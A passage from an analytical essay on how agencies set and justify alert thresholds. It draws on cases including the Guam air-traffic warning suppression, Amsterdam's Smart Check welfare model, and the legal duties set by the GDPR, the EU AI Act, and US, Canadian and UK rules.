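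The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to check him. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system as a contributing factor. Both findings are reprinted in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022). The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* attributes the suppression to "reliability concerns", which makes the system sound broken, when the problem was that it issued too many alerts.

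The crew also received alerts from cockpit equipment that measured the plane's height above the ground, and responded late. About 12 seconds before the crash, an automated voice called "minimums", which should have made them question their position. Nine seconds before the crash, it warned that the plane was sinking too fast, and the first officer replied that the sink rate was okay. Six seconds before the crash, he suggested abandoning the landing, and the captain began to do so two seconds later. The NTSB calculated that if the captain had acted at the "minimums" call, the plane would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

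The crew therefore lost their last good chance by delaying eight seconds. But the NTSB did not attribute the delay to earlier false alarms. The captain was physically tired, confused about whether one of the landing aids was working, and expecting to see the runway at any moment. Someone who knew only that the crew had responded slowly to several automated warnings might easily have blamed alert fatigue.

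The FAA restored the warning system on 23 August, 17 days after the crash, once its staff had adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alerts a day, or one every 80 minutes, which may be annoying but is manageable. The new settings were much better than the temporary measure, which the agency had kept in place for two and a half years.

After the crash, the FAA recertified the system at all 193 sites and flew test planes at 23 of them. It found that the settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not match a new radar there, and that the system at Florence, South Carolina, had an area where alarms were suppressed without anyone knowing. Controllers at those airports had no easy way to notice, because a system that has been switched off is silent, as is a working one when every plane is at a safe height.

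### People who trust alerts too much

Some people make the opposite mistake and follow a system's advice when they have good reason not to. Researchers call this automation bias. If officials who review flagged cases are prone to it, they will leave many of the system's errors uncorrected.

The evidence for automation bias depends heavily on who takes part in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to question automated advice. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks that resembled their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that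 found no bias.

People may follow advice selectively. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to it unduly, but they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Neither result differed significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. If an agency relied on its staff to catch a biased system's mistakes, they would catch fewer of those that matched their own prejudices.

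Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively when researchers gave them a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. According to *Just like I thought*, they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This is reassuring when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means the software is unlikely to change the mind of an officer who is wrong. Alerts therefore have the least influence in cases that officers would not have picked out themselves, which is where they could add the most.

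Two studies of child welfare examined real decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomized trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others. The researchers found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

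These supervisors considered the score but didn't always follow it, and children seem to have benefited. The trial doesn't show what would happen if the highest scores, which get the most attention, were often wrong.

There is less evidence on fraud examiners. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that they may rely too much on an AI system's risk score or favor familiar kinds of fraud, and that agencies should test how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is. The advice is sensible, but the paper is a commentary and does not measure what examiners do.

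Newer AI systems give reasons as well as scores. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that investigated cases and could depart from the verdict of a separate fraud classifier. The agent's explanations for its departures were coherent, but they inspired misplaced confidence and were not a sign of better judgment. The study therefore recommends measuring people's reliance on a system's explanation separately from their reliance on its verdict. The Dutch officers' indifference to explanations suggests that the risk of misplaced confidence may be smaller for people with firm views of their own. A new examiner with a heavy caseload and a close deadline may be more willing to accept a well-written reason to close a case.

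### When fatigue is a safe explanation

Fatigue is best supported as an explanation of how institutions behave. At Guam, FAA staff said they had suppressed the alerts because too many were false. The evidence on tornado warnings is less direct, but the timing, the pattern of errors and the comparison with thunderstorm warnings all suggest that forecasters were responding to complaints about false alarms. In both cases, the people who changed the system could have kept most of its benefit by adjusting it more carefully or by first estimating the harm a missed event could do.

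The evidence that false alarms cause individuals to ignore alerts is weaker. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures make it plausible that false alarms lead some people to disregard tornado warnings, but survey results conflict. Hospital staff and security teams may ignore many alerts because they are tired, because they correctly judge that the alerts don't matter, or because they lack time. Slow responses are even harder to explain, partly because agencies often don't record response times. Chicago's police, for example, didn't record them for many urgent calls.

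To find out whether false alarms are dulling its own reviewers' attention, an agency could add some known fraud cases to the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which ones, and record how often and how quickly they recognize them. If reviewers miss more of these cases after a week with many false alarms than after a quiet week, with the same time for each case, the false alarms are probably the cause. If they miss the same number after both, the agency should look for another explanation before it raises the threshold.

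## Who sets the thresholds, and what the law requires of them

The FAA staff who silenced the warnings at Guam left no record of their reasons. The table compares the seven systems from the earlier sections on whether reasons were recorded and on a few related points. "Threshold" here means the setting that mattered most in each case, such as the level of approval for a Canadian Alert or HMRC's choice to stop payments before checking whether a claimant had a job.

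| System | Who set the threshold | Who could change it | Reasons on record | Who had a say | Who bore the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's outbreak Alerts | agency managers | the same managers | emails, but no formal direction | analysts and managers | health ministries abroad |
| English and German outbreak counts | statisticians working with the health agencies | the agencies | yes, in published papers | mainly agency staff | epidemiologists who check false alarms, people in missed outbreaks |
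| US COVID-19 levels | CDC | CDC | yes, in a published brief | health officials, disease specialists, hospital administrators | people infected before a late "high" rating |
| US tax credit audits | IRS planners and model designers | the IRS | partly, but the criteria are confidential | IRS staff | honest claimants, especially Black ones |
| UK child benefit checks | a workshop of HMRC staff | HMRC | no formal assessment of the risks | HMRC staff | 14,400 eligible families |
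| Train bearings | Norfolk Southern | Norfolk Southern | a definition from billing rules | the railroad industry | people near the track, and partly the railroad |
| Chicago gunshot alerts | SoundThinking, with the police setting the priority | both | a police order and confidential company criteria | the police and the company | people waiting for help after calling 911 |

CDC is the only one of the seven that both consulted outsiders and published its reasons when it made the change. Publication also let readers see that the cut-offs for hospital beds in CDC's brief differed from those in its rule, which was either a mistake or an unexplained choice. Few of the people in the last column had any say in the thresholds. The main exception is the epidemiologists, who have to sort through the false alarms that their own agencies' methods produce.

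### Whether anyone granted this power

Officials in the Netherlands used to decide student grants one applicant at a time, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers took over these decisions. At first the computer only stored information and printed the officials' letters. But standard letters required fixed categories of decision, those categories required a fixed method of assessment, and that method required fixed questions on the form. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and a 1986 law replaced most of them with clerks who typed in forms.

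System designers and lawyers on the design team now defined the terms that the law left vague. Their choices affected every applicant, whereas a prejudiced official could affect only his own. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Politicians had approved the new laws and the spending on computers but, according to Bovens and Zouridis, never openly debated whether the agency should work this way.

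Bovens and Zouridis were describing agencies where the computer makes the decision and a person looks at the case only if somebody objects. An alerting system leaves more to staff, but that may not make it safer. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to a case, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when the program supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Alerting systems support only part of a decision by design, so this finding applies to them more directly than the article's main argument does. In a later chapter, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the argument to organizations that use data science to decide where to intervene, which is a fair description of the IRS and the benefits offices.

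In the United States, the designer often works for a supplier. Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies usually have no input into the "preferences for false positives or false negatives, or confidence thresholds" of the machine-learning systems they buy. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm along with details of how it was developed, and most had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve. Federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, according to a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters quoted in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024).

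Mulligan and Bamberger illustrate the danger with a fraud-detection system that the US Department of Agriculture used to monitor shops that accepted food stamps. In 2002 the department disqualified several shops that served mostly Muslim East African families, after the system flagged purchases minutes apart, payments in round dollars and a few households spending unusually large sums. A reporter found ordinary explanations for all three. The women often shopped in groups and ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and families without cars bought in bulk, sometimes a whole goat at a time. Here, the seemingly technical choice between one model for all shoppers and separate models for different communities determined which families could buy food that met their religious requirements.

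American law makes it easy for an agency to overlook such choices. A federal agency normally has to invite public comment when it adopts a new rule, but contracts and internal management are exempt. In general, only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. The IRS has described its predictive modeling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the design of these systems as policymaking, with expert advice, public participation and written reasons that a court could review.

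Their account fits only some of the seven cases. It describes gunshot detection well, although New York did show a preference between errors in its contract, which penalized missed shootings but not false alarms. CDC, HMRC and the IRS chose their own settings. Canada's contractor made the network's software slow to repair, but the agency's managers raised the level of approval required for Alerts. Better purchasing rules would have changed little in those four cases.

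There are also good reasons to think agencies do have the authority to set thresholds. Legislatures know that no tax office can audit everyone, so when they give one a duty to enforce the law and a limited budget, they leave it to choose its cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, partly because the agency has to balance its priorities against its resources. Officials were choosing cases long before they had software, and their habits are harder to examine than a numerical threshold. Elzayn and colleagues could estimate whom the IRS would have audited under a different objective, but nobody could have made a similar estimate for the Dutch officials who considered whether girls could sew.

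These arguments are strong for agencies, but they do not show that the right person in the agency made the choice. At HMRC, a staff workshop made it, and no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. In Canada, the managers probably did have the authority to raise the level of approval, but they left no explanation for doing so. The arguments are weakest for Norfolk Southern. Congress had not delegated the choice of alarm temperature to the railroad, which set it because the regulator had no rule.

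### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Bovens and Zouridis recommended that agencies publish their decision rules, consult panels of citizens and let people ask for a member of staff to look at their case. Amsterdam did much of this when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city tried the model on live applications from April to July 2023, in these steps:

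1. The model scored every application on 15 data points, drawn from records of the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and past benefits.
2. It labeled the application as worth investigating or not.
3. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application and could send it back for ordinary processing.
4. If the officer agreed with the flag, a colleague investigated.
5. A third employee, in a different department, decided whether to pay.

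Staff could still refer an application with a low score for investigation. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and wrote instructions to discourage staff from trusting it too much.

The city consulted the Participatieraad, a citizens' council on work, participation and income, which gave input on the model's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). Members of the council, which represents welfare recipients, also objected to scoring applicants for signs of fraud at all. The city could change the model in response to comments on its design, but it could satisfy this objection only by ending the scoring.

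When early tests showed bias, the city revised the model by reweighting its training data. A simple form of reweighting gives each past case the following weight:

weight = number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number of such cases

Suppose 300 of 1,000 past investigations found a problem. Applicants born abroad were the subject of 200 investigations, and 100 of those found a problem. If country of birth made no difference, the expected number would be 60, so each of those 100 cases gets a weight of 0.6. The 100 foreign-born applicants with no problem get a weight of 1.4, because the expected number is 140. The same calculation for the 800 applicants born in the Netherlands gives a weight of 1.2 to the 200 cases with a problem and 0.93 to the other 600. After weighting, 30% of each group has a problem, and the model no longer learns that being born abroad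 is itself suspicious.

Reweighting by country of birth is right if investigators used to look harder at people born abroad, but it hides a real difference between the groups if there was one. The training data, like the IRS's ordinary audit results, cannot show which is the case. The city could have learned more by investigating a random sample of applications. The reweighting also does not balance the model's errors between men and women.

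The pilot showed that the model was still neither fair nor effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which published an account of the investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city had presented the model as a way to spare honest applicants an investigation, so even a fair model would have been hard to justify if it was no better at finding the right applications to investigate.

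A bias test's result also holds only for the threshold that the testers used. Suppose that the model wrongly flags 10% of eligible women and 10% of eligible men at a threshold of 0.5, but 30% of the women and 20% of the men at 0.4. An official who lowered the threshold to fill spare review capacity would create the disparity without changing the model. The city's entry in the register lists the kinds of data that the model used but not its threshold, so a reader could not have checked for such a disparity.

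Amsterdam's openness still did a lot of good, and its failure is well known partly because the city measured it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately disclosed everything the journalists asked for, and was confident at the time that its system was fair. In earlier investigations, Lighthouse Reports had waited months or years for this kind of information. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

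The city last changed the model's entry in the register in September 2025, two years after it stopped using the model. The entry lists the model as "out of use" but still describes it as judging applications better than a staff member can and treating most groups more equally than the existing method. It does not mention the pilot's results or explain why the city stopped using the model.

The city's early analysis suggested that caseworkers were treating groups unequally, and stopping the pilot returned the choice to them. Opponents of scoring may still prefer that, because an applicant can argue with a caseworker. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible to prevent completely and can only really be established after it has happened. She suggests that it might be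 better to prevent fraud in the first place. A city that did this would still have to decide which applications to check, but it would have less reason to accept many false alarms.

### When a flag counts as a decision

Amsterdam said that Smart Check involved no automated decisions because employees examined every flag. HMRC said much the same about child benefit. The claim matters in the European Union because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

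The EU's highest court interpreted the article for the first time in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. The case concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

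In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The court held that producing a credit score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender would owe her one that it could not give because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

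By this reasoning, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee carry out what the system has determined. HMRC's first rollout would be a strong candidate for the article, because the staff who stopped payments had hardly any information they could use to overrule a match. However, the judgment does not bind British courts, since the UK had left the EU. Smart Check is a weaker candidate, because a flag led to a check and perhaps an investigation, and other employees then gathered evidence before anyone decided on the benefit. A court might still treat an intrusive investigation as a significant effect, particularly if officers approved nearly every flag, but the SCHUFA ruling does not settle that.

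Under this test, a less accurate system could face less legal scrutiny, even though it sends far more innocent people to the reviewers. If 90% of a system's flags are correct, careful reviewers will uphold nearly all of them, so the system will appear to make the decisions. If only 10% are correct, the reviewers will reject most of them, and the system will appear only to advise.

If a flag does count as a decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies. The exception useful to public agencies allows automated decisions that a law authorizes, provided that the law includes suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. According to the Court, the safeguards must include the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, as well as measures to reduce errors. Article 22 can therefore force a government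 to get its parliament's permission to score people, but parliament can grant it without discussing how high a score must be to trigger a flag.

People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that Article 22 covers. This might help a family that loses its payments, but not people whom a system overlooks, since nobody has made a decision about them. It also does not apply to alerts about outbreak counts or wheel bearings, which involve no decision about a person.

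### Which alerting systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, regulates systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest requirements for lawful systems apply to those it calls "high-risk", many of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also includes systems that dispatch the police and other emergency services or prioritize calls.

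Smart Check would probably be high-risk for the first reason if Amsterdam were still using it, and a gunshot detector used to send out patrols might be high-risk for the second. Outbreak counts are not on the list. Tax audits are mostly excluded too, because under the preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement tools. However, a model that checks a refundable credit like the EITC might fall under benefits. Detectors on trains come under separate product rules, so few of the Act's provisions would apply to them.

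The Act also covers only software that counts as AI, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. CDC's cut-offs, Norfolk Southern's alarm temperature and HMRC's test for 12 weeks without a return flight all look like rules of that kind. Three of the most consequential thresholds in the table would therefore fall outside the Act whatever the agency used them for, while a machine-learning model that did the same job more accurately might be covered.

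Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that do not pose a significant risk, including those that perform only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Without that limit, an agency could claim the exemption for almost any alert by describing it as preparation for a human decision. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, reliability or behavior, and so includes fraud scores. The exemption is more likely to cover a program that checks whether an applicant has filled in every box on a form.

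A supplier that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed two items from that entry, including a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public can no longer read the summary.

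The amendment also postponed the main requirements, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as benefit decisions |
| 2 August 2028 | requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

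A city that introduced a benefits model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply, unless the city made a significant change to the model's design. The amendment does not specify whether moving a threshold counts as a significant change. Raising a threshold can change who loses a payment as much as a new model can, but an engineer would normally call it a change of setting.

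The amendment does help with testing by letting agencies and suppliers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias if they cannot do so with other data. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. An EU agency that knew as little about its claimants as DWP did would have more freedom to look for bias, but under the regulation the new provision does not require it to.

Once the requirements apply, a supplier of a high-risk system must document its main design choices, the trade-offs it made and what the system is meant to optimize. That comes close to requiring reasons for a threshold. However, the documents go to regulators, and the supplier writes them even though the agency using the system may set the threshold. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed systems. That assessment would be a natural place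 to explain the threshold, but public bodies are not asked to do so.

### American, Canadian and British rules

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets the US rules for federal agencies. It applies mainly to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who run them and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. As with the GDPR, whether the rules apply depends largely on how strongly staff rely on the output. The IRS could argue that the principal basis for taking away a credit is the examiner's findings, not the risk score, even though the score prompted the examination.

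Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making reaches further into systems that only assist, because it applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision. The department must complete an "algorithmic impact assessment", a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels carry more requirements, including outside review and more human involvement. The directive would not have helped with GPHIN, because an Alert about an outbreak abroad is not an administrative decision about anybody.

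Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments should publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The government published the standard in 2021 and later made it mandatory for central departments. Departments can withhold details that would help people cheat. This is reasonable for a fraud model, but it also lets them withhold the threshold, which is the number outsiders would most want to know.

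| Rule | Must someone justify the threshold? | Must someone publish it? | What if it changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | not specifically | no, but an affected person can ask about the logic | no specific duty |
| EU AI Act | design choices and trade-offs, in documents for regulators | no | new assessment if the modification is substantial |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | not specifically | no | general duty to monitor |
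| Canada's directive | not specifically | no, but the impact assessment is public | updated assessment if the system's functionality or scope changes |
| UK transparency standard | not specifically | no, but a description of the tool is public | no specific duty |

An agency could comply with all five rules and still lower a threshold without telling anyone outside the agency. The American pipeline rule is older and applies only to control rooms, but it is stricter on this point. It requires operators to verify their alarm set points every year and check every month for alarms that someone has switched off. It does not require a company to explain why it chose a value.
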